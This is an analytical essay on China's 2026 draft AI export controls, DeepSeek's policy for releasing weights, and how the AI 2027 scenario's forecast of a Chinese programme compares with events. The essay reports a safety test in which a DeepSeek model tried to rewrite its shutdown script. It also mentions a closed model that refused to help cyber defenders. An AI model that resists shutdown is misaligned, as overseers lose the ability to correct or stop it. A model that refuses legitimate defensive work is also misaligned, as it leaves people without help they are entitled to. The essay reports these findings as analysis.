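The catalogue has two grades, prohibited and restricted. Companies could not export a prohibited technology and would need a licence to export a restricted one, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which draws on the annex. The ministries want to prohibit 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26.

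According to published accounts of the annex, the ministries would restrict a large model if its training took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, if it had two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or if it ranked among the ten best models in the world. The spokesperson did not repeat these figures and said only that most of the listed technologies had specific technical indicators.

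The 10²⁶ threshold has an American precedent. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that covered the weights of some advanced closed models and used the same training-compute threshold. The US government abandoned the rule that May, the same month that a Chinese commerce ministry website published a Chinese translation, which its translators hoped would be useful to "relevant departments". Chinese officials therefore had access to the American text, though that doesn't show whether they copied the number. The American rule did not cover published weights, whereas the Chinese ministries want companies to come to them before publishing.

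Some leading models already exceed the draft's limit of two trillion parameters. Science and Technology Daily reported in July that Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion and was the largest open model in the world. An August article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, puts Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion. If the ministries keep the limit, they will probably be restricting many ordinary models within a year or two, though the spokesperson did promise to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

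The ranking test would adjust by itself, since a model drops out of the top ten as better ones appear. But rankings of language models disagree, so the result would depend on who does the ranking, and a model can be first at programming and twentieth at something else. A developer also has to decide whether to apply before releasing a model, when it can't be sure of the model's rank.

The proposed bans mostly cover systems that companies would be unlikely to publish. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), they apply to the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and the core of government. Zhao Qiuyan, an industry researcher quoted there, described the draft as banning "core" models and restricting "important" ones. The draft would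 also restrict voiceprint recognition and the design of certain stacked AI chips.

The ministries want to ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and keeps altering it, while AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would only need a licence. The spokesperson described technology that attackers could use against infrastructure, the defence industry or government systems, which suggests the ban is aimed at specialised tools. But any model that is very good at programming can write some malicious code if its user removes the safeguards, so officials who wanted to block the export of a general-purpose model could try to argue that the ban covered it. If they succeeded, no licence would be available.

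Legal scholars at a roundtable in May had discussed stricter schemes. The ministries adopted the idea of grades but made the middle grade much less strict for open models.

The motives for the draft controls look mixed. The spokesperson gave safety reasons, speaking of "non-state actors" getting hold of dangerous tools and repeating the demand that AI always stay under human control. Chip designs and computing clusters are presumably on the list to keep them from foreign competitors, who have far more use for them than a criminal gang does. The office chosen to receive public comments is another small clue. In December 2022 the ministry asked for comments on an earlier revision of the catalogue to go to its department for trade in services, but in October 2026 it directed them to its Security and Control Bureau.

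### Public models and new releases

The ministries would exclude from the controls any technology already in the public domain, whether through open source or academic papers. The exclusion covers the weights of R1, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, so nobody would need permission to send them abroad or install them for a foreign customer. The government loses nothing by excluding these weights, because it couldn't get them back.

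A new model's weights, by contrast, are private until the developer uploads them, so the upload is the export. The ministries propose an automatic licence for this case, which the spokesperson said would "basically" (基本) let a company export as soon as it had filed (即报即出). The same treatment would apply to Chinese companies that run their own data centres abroad, have chips made abroad, do joint research with foreign resources or help write international standards. The spokesperson promised further help for exports to members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization when the exports are needed for training, sharing technology or writing common rules.

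The spokesperson introduced these provisions with the words 鼓励开源开放、合作共享, "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Xi Jinping had used almost the same words in Shanghai in July. Three months later, officials were using the line to justify an exemption from export controls, the kind of borrowing from Xi's speeches that Sheehan describes.

Even an automatic licence benefits the state, first by giving it information. If the licence form resembles the registration form, the ministry will learn which company is about to publish what, and for which uses, before any foreigner can download it. Officials outside the industry have otherwise had to learn of many releases from the news or personal contacts.

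Officials could also use the licence to delay a release, which matters because a model can lose its lead in a month. Under the State Council's regulations on technology trade, they have up to thirty working days to examine an ordinary application to export a restricted technology, and the exporter may not seriously negotiate a contract until they approve. Automatic licensing is meant to spare open-source developers that wait, but the spokesperson gave no deadline for issuing the licences, and the word "basically" leaves room for exceptions.

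It is unclear whether officials could refuse an automatic licence, since neither the announcement nor the spokesperson gave any grounds for doing so. An official who wanted to block a release would more likely argue that the model did not qualify for one, because it belonged on the prohibited list or because the release was not really open source. The company would then need to go through the ordinary review, where officials can refuse. The licence would therefore give regulators a standard way to block releases, which they had lacked in July, even if they rarely used it.

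Several practical points are still open, including what "open source" means here and who counts as the recipient of a file that anyone can download. Strict definitions of open source exclude licences with commercial conditions, such as Kimi K3's. The ministries will probably accept any public release of weights, but they have not said so. A company that publishes weights for anyone to download can hardly name a country of destination.

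It's also unclear how the draft treats a developer who uploads weights only to a Chinese site that foreigners can visit. Many models are modifications of older ones. If a company fine-tunes a public model with three trillion parameters and publishes the result, most of what it publishes was already public, but the new weights weren't. A strict official could require each of the thousands of such developers to get a licence.

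### Hosted access and deployment abroad

The spokesperson said that the test for any kind of overseas business is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. A foreigner who types a question into DeepSeek's app receives an answer, not the model. The ministries therefore leave out hosted services, even when the model behind them is restricted. This is how the rules would apply to a restricted model:

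| How foreigners get the model | Under the proposed controls? | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or subscription software | No | None |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | No | None |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Yes | Automatic licence possible |
| By downloading newly published weights | Yes | Automatic licence |
| By downloading weights that are already public | No | None |
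| On a foreign customer's own servers, from a private copy | Yes | Ordinary licence |

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) predicts that the distinction will let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing watches transfers of sensitive technology more closely. The distinction also slightly favours hosted access over open release, because a company can sell hosted access to its best model worldwide without seeking permission but must file before giving the same model away. The filing is a light burden that would hardly deter a company that already wanted to publish, though it might deter one that was undecided.

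The exemption for hosted services is consistent with protecting know-how, since a competitor learns much less from a model's answers than from its weights, though it can still use the answers for distillation. It is also consistent with preventing misuse, because a company can still monitor the users of a model it hosts and block them. The exemption fits poorly with a plan to deny foreigners the benefits of Chinese AI.

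The entry for devices doesn't fit with the others, because a lightweight model can't run on a phone in Jakarta unless its weights have left China. The ministries may have assumed that models small enough for a phone are too weak to matter. That is true now, but developers keep improving small models.

### A model with three trillion parameters

The three tests can produce different results for the same model. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with three trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Like most very large models, it is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts, only a few of which process any given token. This one uses 60 billion parameters for each token.

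A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token: about two to process the token and four to work out how to correct the parameters. For this model that gives

6 × 60 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is about a seventh of the limit. The company would need some 280 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ with the same design. The estimate leaves out later rounds of training, which have become expensive, but those would have to use about six times as much compute as the main run to change the answer.

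The model is nevertheless restricted, because it has three trillion parameters and the limit is two trillion. This assumes that the ministries count all parameters, not only the active ones. If they counted only active parameters, this model and nearly every other in existence would be far below the limit. A model without separate experts can exceed the compute limit while staying under the parameter limit. For example, training a model with one trillion parameters, all active, on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the compute limit, but the model has only half the parameters needed to reach the parameter limit.

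Now the company wants to publish the weights. If it does so before the final catalogue takes effect, it must check whether the model is on the list and, finding that it is, register. An open licence permits people abroad to use the technology, so the release most naturally counts as licensing for overseas use. The company files a form describing the model and its purposes, and has to enter something for the recipient even though an open release has no specific one. As the announcement is worded, it can then upload the weights.

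After the final catalogue takes effect, a developer must have a licence before releasing a model. It first checks that the model does not fall under a ban. This should be easy for the ban on models trained on sensitive state data, but harder for the one on malicious code. It then applies for the automatic licence and, if the system works as the spokesperson described, gets it almost immediately.

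Once the weights are online, they are in the public domain and the controls no longer apply to them. A bank in Brazil can install the model the next morning without Chinese approval. If the company had kept the weights private and sold the bank a copy of the same model for its own servers, the sale would have needed an ordinary licence with a full review. This difference in treatment makes sense only if the government wants open releases to continue. If its main aim were to keep the weights out of foreign hands, it would make publication harder than a private sale.

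The company could also avoid the parameter limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking test seems designed to prevent that, because a smaller model would still be restricted if it ranked in the world's top ten.

### The first registrations

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, the state broadcaster's commentary account, Yuyuan Tantian, posted that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedure. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval. *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reported that the companies had registered and completed the compliance process for open releases and overseas licensing. The announcement requires registration and does not mention approval, so "registration" is probably the more accurate term. Companies and officials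 may treat the two as the same in practice.

Judging by the registrations, officials accept that companies should register the publication of weights, which settles one of the doubts about the rules. 财联社 also learned that MiniMax's filing covered "some recently released and soon to be released models", so a company can apparently register several models at once and before they are finished. If technology in the public domain is exempt, it is unclear why MiniMax included models that were already out. Perhaps it was also licensing private versions of them to foreign customers, or was being careful.

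State media wanted foreigners to know that "AI companies can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual", in the words of Yuyuan Tantian, quoted by Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. A securities analyst told 财联社 that foreign customers had been holding back because they were unsure of the legal risks of Chinese models, and that a working procedure would reassure them. The founder of an AI start-up that sells to foreign businesses said smaller companies had previously been cautious because they had to guess what was allowed. They still have to guess to some extent, because the ministry leaves it to them to decide whether they are covered.

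ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration did not open a market to DeepSeek. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a commentary in Singapore's Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was not cutting off the supply of open models but was making clear that it could. That seems a fair description of the draft, because its easy treatment of open source rests on a "convenience measure" that the ministries can withdraw much faster than they could write a new control.

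### What companies released

The announcement did not stop the release of open models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that people could download the weights of Z.ai's new GLM-5.3. Z.ai had taken part in the ministry's talks that summer, but Yuyuan Tantian named only DeepSeek and MiniMax as having registered. Z.ai may have judged that its model was below the thresholds, or it may have registered without publicity.

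Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later, on 4 November. The gap had been eleven days for Kimi K3 in July, before there was any duty to register, so if Moonshot registered the new model, registration does not seem to have delayed the weights. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from the company's scores that it was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale.

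Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills", that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. That was still far above the previous model's 33 per cent. Since training takes months, Moonshot must have decided to filter the data before the draft export controls came out, though perhaps not before the summer's talks. The 2025 safety framework had proposed the same kind of filtering for material on weapons of mass destruction.

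Alibaba, by contrast, launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in "Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals" (November 2026), and claimed that it rivalled the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Commercial reasons are a more likely explanation than a quiet official request. Alibaba had also kept the top version of Qwen 3.6 closed earlier in the year, apparently for commercial reasons. Under the draft it could have published Qwen4-Max's weights with an automatic licence, and Moonshot had published a very strong model less than two weeks earlier. But an official request would look the same from outside, and a single release can't rule it out. If Alibaba publishes the weights some months later, as companies often do once a model is no longer their best, that would also count against a government ban.

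### DeepSeek's own conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December DeepSeek published a twelve-page summary of its policy on severe risks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes it as the first such Chinese policy written specifically for open-weight releases. In the summary, DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. But offering a model as a hosted service and publishing its weights now require separate internal approvals, so the company can approve one without the other.

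DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest model already available to download and with the leading closed models. It will make separate comparisons for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself. A model with modest average scores can still be the most dangerous one available in one of these areas.

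If a new model is weaker than the best open one in a given field, DeepSeek rates it L1 and releases it by the normal procedure. DeepSeek reasons that a criminal gains nothing from a model worse than one that is already free. A model is L2 if it equals or beats the best open model but is weaker than the leading closed ones. The company must then analyse how close the model comes to certain red lines, take measures to reduce the risk, test the model without its guardrails, consider releasing it in stages, and get the consent of an ethics committee with at least seven members. A model is L3 if it matches or beats the leading closed ones. DeepSeek will publish its weights only if the analysis shows a documented margin of safety and the committee agrees.

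Testing without guardrails matters because many of a hosted model's safeguards are separate filters on the company's servers, which people who download the weights don't get. About a week before the policy came out, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 per cent of test runs without the provider's filters and 12 per cent of runs with them. DeepSeek's red lines refer to a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

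The policy's comparison with other models is a weakness. Whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model, the L1 threshold rises, and DeepSeek can release a more dangerous model by the normal procedure than it could before. If every developer used the same rule, each could cite the last release to justify the next. The red-line analysis limits this for L2 and L3 models, but ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and has not promised to publish the full analysis for its strongest models. DeepSeek will state in each model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it decided to publish.

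DeepSeek's policy and the ministries' draft would often classify the same model differently. The draft restricts the three-trillion-parameter model in the example because of its size, but DeepSeek would rate it L1 if it was worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro in all four fields. A small model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens might meet none of the ministries' three tests for large models, but DeepSeek would rate it L3. A company's staff can measure such abilities before release more easily than a trade ministry can, but a ministry can impose rules on a company that has no policy.

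The approvals that DeepSeek describes are internal and involve no government officials, but they make it easier for the company to withhold a top model's weights without appearing to have abandoned openness. If it withholds them, outsiders may find it very hard to tell whether the ethics committee, the sales department or the government made the decision.

### The draft after the comment period

The comment period ended on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December. The most recent revision, which added battery cathode technology among other changes, took about half a year, from a call for comments in January 2025 to the final version on 15 July. A larger revision before that took nearly a year. The ministry published the draft on 30 December 2022, took comments for about a month, and issued the final catalogue on 21 December 2023, with effect from the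 same day. At either pace, the AI controls would become law between spring and autumn 2027, and companies would be registering their exports until then.

The ministries made concessions during the revision that ended in 2023. The law firm Han Kun compared the draft with the final version and found that, after the consultation, the ministries had cut the catalogue further and narrowed or clarified several of the new entries on advanced technology in response to industry comments. They had planned to add seven technologies but added four. The current revision may go differently, because its main purpose is to add controls, while the 2023 revision mostly removed them. The spokesperson said that the ministries had already consulted the main companies before publishing the draft, so the final version could come sooner and with fewer changes.

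Developers would gain most from a clearer definition of open source, a deadline for the automatic licence, and a narrow reading of the ban on malicious code. The two-trillion limit is also an obvious candidate for revision. If the ministries take a year to finalise the rules, Chinese companies may have published many models above that size before any of them needs a licence.

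## AI 2027's Chinese programme compared with events to December 2026

*AI 2027* has China start its secret programme in mid-2026, so the first steps should have happened by December 2026. As far as outsiders can tell, most have not. Chinese laboratories still compete with one another, and some still publish their best models. But parts of the programme would be hard to see from outside, and the Chinese state has put money and equipment into AI in ways that could one day serve a central project.

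### The programme in the scenario

AI 2027 invents a leading Chinese company, "DeepCent", rather than choosing among DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind "OpenBrain", a fictional American company. China has about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, and Chinese-made chips are about three years behind the best. The General Secretary has long preferred factories to software companies, but hawks in the Party warn him that China can no longer ignore the race to AGI.

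He then starts to nationalise Chinese AI research. AI companies immediately begin sharing information, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The state creates a guarded Centralised Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, on the coast of Jiangsu province. It contains a giant data centre, and secure housing and offices that the researchers will eventually move into.

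According to the footnotes in the authorised copy that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the companies at first exchange only ideas, because they are busy finishing their own work. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and divide tasks among their data centres, so that one trains a new model while another runs experiments. The collective uses almost half of China's AI computing power. The rest runs services such as social media recommendations, or is in small clusters too scattered to be useful. The share of new chips going to the zone rises from more than 80 per cent to over 90 per cent by the end of the year.

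AI 2027 measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. In its scenario, China has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s in mid-2025 and adds another 1.5 million within a year: 450,000 from smuggled chips, 800,000 from Huawei chips and 250,000 from legal imports. By February 2027 the zone has the equivalent of 2 million H100s, or 40 per cent of the national total, and draws two gigawatts, roughly the output of two large reactors. By August it has 5 million, or 60 per cent. According to the main text, "almost all" of China's computing power is working for DeepCent by then, but the figures in the footnote add up to only 75 per cent.

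Pooling does not close the gap with OpenBrain, so in February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy the file in 25 pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because the zone has cut its outside connections. In August DeepCent is two months behind, but it is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace and will have to train its own models from then on.

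AI 2027 gives almost no role to the open models that Chinese companies were already publishing. Its chapter on early 2026 mentions one open-weight model among several rivals to an older OpenBrain system, but doesn't give the model's nationality. Its account of the Centralized Development Zone doesn't mention a ban on open releases. The reader has to infer that China would stop publishing its best models, but the inference is fair because a sealed site working with stolen weights would be unlikely to release the results.

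### Why the authors expected centralisation

AI 2027 has China pool its chips mainly because it is short of them. *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's reply to readers who thought its scenario underrated China, estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent. But the American chips are divided among companies. Google has about 15 per cent of the world total and OpenAI between 5 and 10 per cent, while DeepSeek has barely 1 per cent. The group thinks progress depends on how much computing power a single project can use, so a country with fewer chips can partly compensate by pooling them. In the scenario, China pools two-thirds of its chips, or 10 per cent of the world total, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent.

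The leading Chinese project would therefore need about ten times DeepSeek's share. The post lists fast and nearly complete centralisation among its "conservative assumptions", meaning ones that favour China and so make an American lead harder to predict. Assuming this is a sensible way to estimate how close China could get, but it is less useful for predicting what Chinese leaders are likely to do. The post also gives a reason for them not to centralise: many researchers will quit if a government isolates them on a military base and bans their phones.

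AI 2027 describes its scenario as a best guess that is highly uncertain, and it gives no probability for Chinese nationalisation. It calls its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest, and the Chinese programme starts within that period. But the grounding came from extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, none of which predicts a decision by the Politburo.

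The AI Futures Project's later reviews barely cover the Chinese programme. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, but it assessed only events due in 2025. If the Chinese programme slipped at the same rate, its start would move from mid-2026 to about March 2027 (23 months after publication instead of 15), and the full merger from mid-2027 to autumn 2028. This adjustment is rough, because political decisions may not follow the pace of test scores. Even so, the forecast may have failed so far only because its dates were too early.

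In April 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland changed their dates again, bringing their forecasts for automated coding forward by about a year and a half, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). In July Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario about what governments should do, puts superintelligence in 2030 unless Washington and Beijing act to delay it. The project also published a forecast of Chinese chip-making technology in June, but its list of posts up to October includes no review of the nationalisation forecast.

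### The forecasts one by one

The table gives the dates from the original scenario. "Not observable" means the public record would probably look the same whether or not the forecast had come true.

| Forecast | Date in the scenario | Public record to December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About six months in August | Matched |
| Nationalisation of AI research | Begins mid-2026 | Competing companies with separate owners | Not matched |
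| Laboratories share research privately | Begins mid-2026 | No known scheme | Not observable |
| Almost half of computing power pooled | Mid-2026 | Many separate data centres | Not matched |
| Secret, sealed programme | In place by February 2027 | No known programme | Not observable |
| Best models not published | Implied from mid-2026 | Moonshot published its best; Alibaba did not | Not matched |
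| Theft of American weights | February 2027 | No known theft | Not observable |

AI 2027 did well in forecasting the gap between American and Chinese models. Raschka estimated that it had narrowed to about three months by December 2026, but the estimate covers only models on public sale, and American companies withhold some of their strongest ones. China got this close without merging its laboratories, so its leaders have less reason to try a merger than the Chinese leaders in AI 2027's scenario.

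The forecast that China's leadership would turn to AI is harder to assess. Xi Jinping gave his most prominent speech on the subject in July 2026, almost exactly when AI 2027's fictional General Secretary commits to AI. But official plans still focus mostly on getting people to use AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal was "not to achieve AGI" but to make use of AI as a powerful technology (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). That describes the published policy well, but leaders who had privately changed their minds might keep publishing the same plans for a while.

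Something like the scenario's trigger did occur. By early July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos, a general-purpose model that had become very good at hacking, had reportedly alarmed Chinese officials, much as OpenBrain alarms the hawks in AI 2027. In the known response, officials discussed limiting foreign access to Chinese models, then drafted export controls that let companies publish weights after filing. These measures mainly addressed who could obtain a model and did not restructure the companies that make the models.

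AI 2027's nationalisation forecast allows China a year to merge its AI companies, so the merger was not due to be complete by December 2026. The first half of that year has passed, however, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax remain separate companies. There is no public sign of senior researchers leaving them for a common employer. Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. It would be odd for the government to allow this shortly before taking them over. In October, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered their own models with the Ministry of Commerce, as competing exporters would.

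A state order for Chinese laboratories to exchange ideas would be easy to hide, since it might need only a few meetings and a secure mailing list. The laboratories already learn a great deal from one another's published weights and technical reports. Publication gives them part of what the fictional collective in AI 2027 wants, but it also gives OpenAI and Anthropic the same material.

China Mobile's Huanxin platform is the clearest public example of pooled computing power. It began with about 2,000 processors, and state telecom companies opened it to many users. The fictional zone in AI 2027 has the equivalent of 2 million H100s in February 2027. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system that links up to 8,192 Huawei processors to work as one computer. Even if each processor equalled an H100, the zone would need about 244 of these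 systems. Customers can connect several of them, so such a cluster is technically conceivable, but it would be a very large purchase for a country short of chips.

A two-gigawatt site at Tianwan would also be hard to hide, because it would need substations, cooling and a great deal of construction, all of which satellites can photograph. No such complex is publicly known to exist there. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Kokotajlo's group estimates that about 99 per cent of AI computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare under a treaty. A smaller secret cluster is much more plausible and could do useful military work, but it would not hold half of China's computing power.

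Reported travel restrictions on staff at private laboratories and the order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus show that Beijing wants to keep AI talent and know-how in China. It could want this with or without a secret programme. The sealed site in AI 2027 is not due until early 2027, and if such a site existed, ordinary laboratories could still work in public as they do now.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, well after the Chinese programme turns secret in AI 2027. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in October. These were among the strongest Chinese models of the time, so the forecast of secrecy has been wrong for the industry as a whole. Qwen4-Max is a partial exception, as Alibaba has kept it closed, probably for commercial reasons. A company could still have a better model that it has never announced.

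**Stolen weights.** American complaints have so far concerned distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's CSET discussed recent "distillation attacks" by Chinese companies in testimony to the Senate in April, according to CSET (2026). Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, also argues for limiting what Chinese laboratories can get from America, but Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells models that compete with theirs. Distillation can pass on many of a model's skills without a break-in, but it does not give the copier the weights.

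In the July interview, Kokotajlo argued that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the American laboratories would slow the Chinese ones too. If he is right, China can stay close behind cheaply through distillation and has less need for a risky theft. A theft could still happen, or may already have happened without becoming public, since both the victim and the thief might prefer to keep it quiet.

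### The "whole-nation system" and the state's own resources

The official phrase that sounds most like *AI 2027* is the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制). Under the old system, the state directed people, money and factories towards one goal, such as building the atomic bomb or launching China's first satellite. The new version gives companies and the market a larger role. Li Qiang used the phrase for core technologies in general in his March 2025 Work Report. Xi applied it to AI at a Politburo study session that April, the month *AI 2027* came out.

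Officials can use the phrase to justify a very centralised project, but they also use it for much looser arrangements. The Party's October 2025 proposal for the Five-Year Plan calls for exceptional measures under the system in integrated circuits, machine tools, advanced instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but does not list AI.

The chip industry suggests how Beijing would run AI if it made it a serious priority. *AI 2027* contrasts the Party's serious effort on semiconductors with its earlier neglect of AI. The state has paid for the semiconductor effort through large investment funds since 2014, and it has pushed chip makers, equipment suppliers and customers such as Huawei to work together. These are still separate companies, and some of them compete. If Beijing treated AI the same way, laboratories would probably get more money and more instructions before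 any merger.

In January 2025 the state's third chip fund and a Shanghai investment company set up a national AI investment fund with about 60 billion yuan (roughly 8 billion dollars). In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain alone spends 100 billion dollars on its data centre network by late 2025. The Chinese fund is much too small to pay for a project that size, though Beijing could enlarge it. Buying shares in AI companies gives the state votes and inside information, which would help if it later wanted a merger. But spreading money across several companies also helps them stay independent of one another, so the fund is not evidence of a single programme.

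China has several public AI laboratories, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. In 2021, researchers from Peng Cheng, Huawei and Peking University were among those who trained PanGu-α, a language model with 200 billion parameters, on a cluster of 2,048 Huawei processors. People from a company, a university and a state institute shared one machine to build one model, which is a small example of what AI 2027 describes, but they published a paper about the work. The Shanghai laboratory also publishes the weights of its Intern models, so a state laboratory can release models openly, much as the companies do. These laboratories have added to the number of Chinese developers without absorbing the others.

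Since 2022 the Chinese government has been building a national computing network around eight regional hubs. The policy, called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", moves work from crowded coastal cities to inland provinces with cheaper power. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer tied the network to the chip shortage. The network spreads work over many sites and serves many customers, whereas the zone in AI 2027 concentrates chips in one place for one customer.

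A system that let the government see which processors were idle across the country, and assign jobs to them, could still be useful to a central programme. In the first months of AI 2027's scenario, the collective has no giant data centre and divides its work among the companies' existing ones. Such a system would provide some of what that requires. Training one very large model across distant sites is difficult, however, because the processors must constantly exchange results. The Five-Year Plan's feasibility studies for ultra-large clusters would be a more direct step towards the scenario if they led to construction.

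**Military research.** The State Council told civilian and military developers to share resources as early as 2017, and some of this certainly happens in secret. In 2024, researchers linked to the Academy of Military Science, a Chinese military research institute, described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built on Meta's open-weight Llama. The armed forces can use Chinese open models in the same way, benefiting from civilian laboratories' work without taking them over. A separate classified project may well exist, since most large militaries have several, but there is no public evidence that one has absorbed China's leading AI companies.

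With these programmes in place, the state could assemble a large AI project faster than a government starting from nothing. But they have different owners, budgets and users, and are not one merged programme.

### Critics of the scenario's China

Many early readers thought the authors had made China too weak, especially after DeepSeek's success. *Why America Wins* argues that computing power matters more than talent. In the authors' model of AI research, adding AI systems equivalent to a thousandfold increase in top researchers speeds up progress only 25 times, because the researchers run short of computing power for experiments. By that estimate, even two to four times as much human talent would hardly help China. The authors concede that China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s and would be in a strong position if the decisive period came that late. That possibility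 matters more now than it did in 2025, because they now forecast superintelligence in 2030.

FutureSearch, whose forecasters had worked on the scenario's timelines, doubted China's importance for a different reason. Its April 2026 review found striking similarities between the scenario and events in America, such as Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to only about 40 organisations. It said China was "noticeably absent", or its activity was unknown, and took this as evidence against a major Chinese role. The judgement was a little early, since the fictional programme starts in mid-2026 and is supposed to be secret. The releases and official measures of the following months were better evidence because they showed what Chinese companies and ministries were doing.

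*SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* also criticises the scenario's influence, objecting that readers broadly took it as a warning about competition with China and citing an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. *Why America Wins*, by the scenario's authors, had said that they would be happiest if the two countries stopped racing and agreed on rules. It also said that enforcing chip controls should be the US government's top priority if it understood the stakes, which helps to explain why some readers took the scenario as a warning about competition. *AI 2040* centres on a verified agreement between the two governments.

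In July 2026 three China specialists at ChinaTalk, Irene Zhang, Aqib Zakaria and Lily Ottinger, discussed nationalisation as one of three possible futures in *Kimi and Xi*. In the first, which they call "Let It Rip", companies go on releasing powerful open models. In the written version, *China's Mythos Moment*, Z.ai publishes a fictional GLM 6, and Beijing then introduces stricter licences that also cover hacking skills. In the second, the government has companies share the strongest models with important institutions first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The October export draft is closest to the licensing at the end of the first story, though its automatic licence for open models is less strict.

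The criticism most relevant to open models is that AI 2027 never explains why Chinese companies publish them, and so doesn't explain well why they would stop. Critics suggested several reasons to continue. Free models reduce the profits that Western companies can expect, and perhaps the investment they attract. If AI is most valuable when combined with factories, China gains when everyone has it, because China has so many factories. Open models also let Beijing present the United States as the country that keeps technology to itself. The critics added that senior officials would barely notice a modest lag in algorithms, and could easily lose more by running the laboratories badly than they gained by merging them.

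Defenders of AI 2027 replied that nationalisation could be light, with the companies still running but required to use one another's models and methods. They also thought that any responsible publisher would eventually stop releasing models for download, because terrorists could use them to make biological weapons. They conceded more on open source, accepting that China might keep publishing models indefinitely while it was behind, and expecting its incentives to change only if its leaders believed they were winning. This makes the scenario easier to reconcile with the releases of 2026, but it also makes those releases a weaker test of it.

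## How much official support for open source proves about a secret programme

Chinese officials have praised open source for nine years, and Chinese companies still publish some of their best models. These facts are evidence against a secret AI programme only to the extent that things would look different if Beijing had one. A government running a merged programme like the one in *AI 2027* could easily go on praising open source, but it would find it much harder to let the laboratories go on publishing, so the releases are better evidence against such a programme than the praise is. A smaller classified project could run alongside any number of open releases, so neither the praise nor the releases are much evidence against one.

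### What a release gives away

Official statements of support are weak evidence because a government can make them whether or not it means them. An act is better evidence if it would set back a government with other plans. Publishing a strong model is such an act because rivals can use it straight away. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, gives an example in Asia Society's collection on the 2026 Shanghai conference. In a cyber incident involving OpenAI that Hugging Face disclosed, the defenders used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because a closed American model had refused to help. A state that wanted to keep its best AI as an advantage over the United States would be unlikely to give it to American companies.

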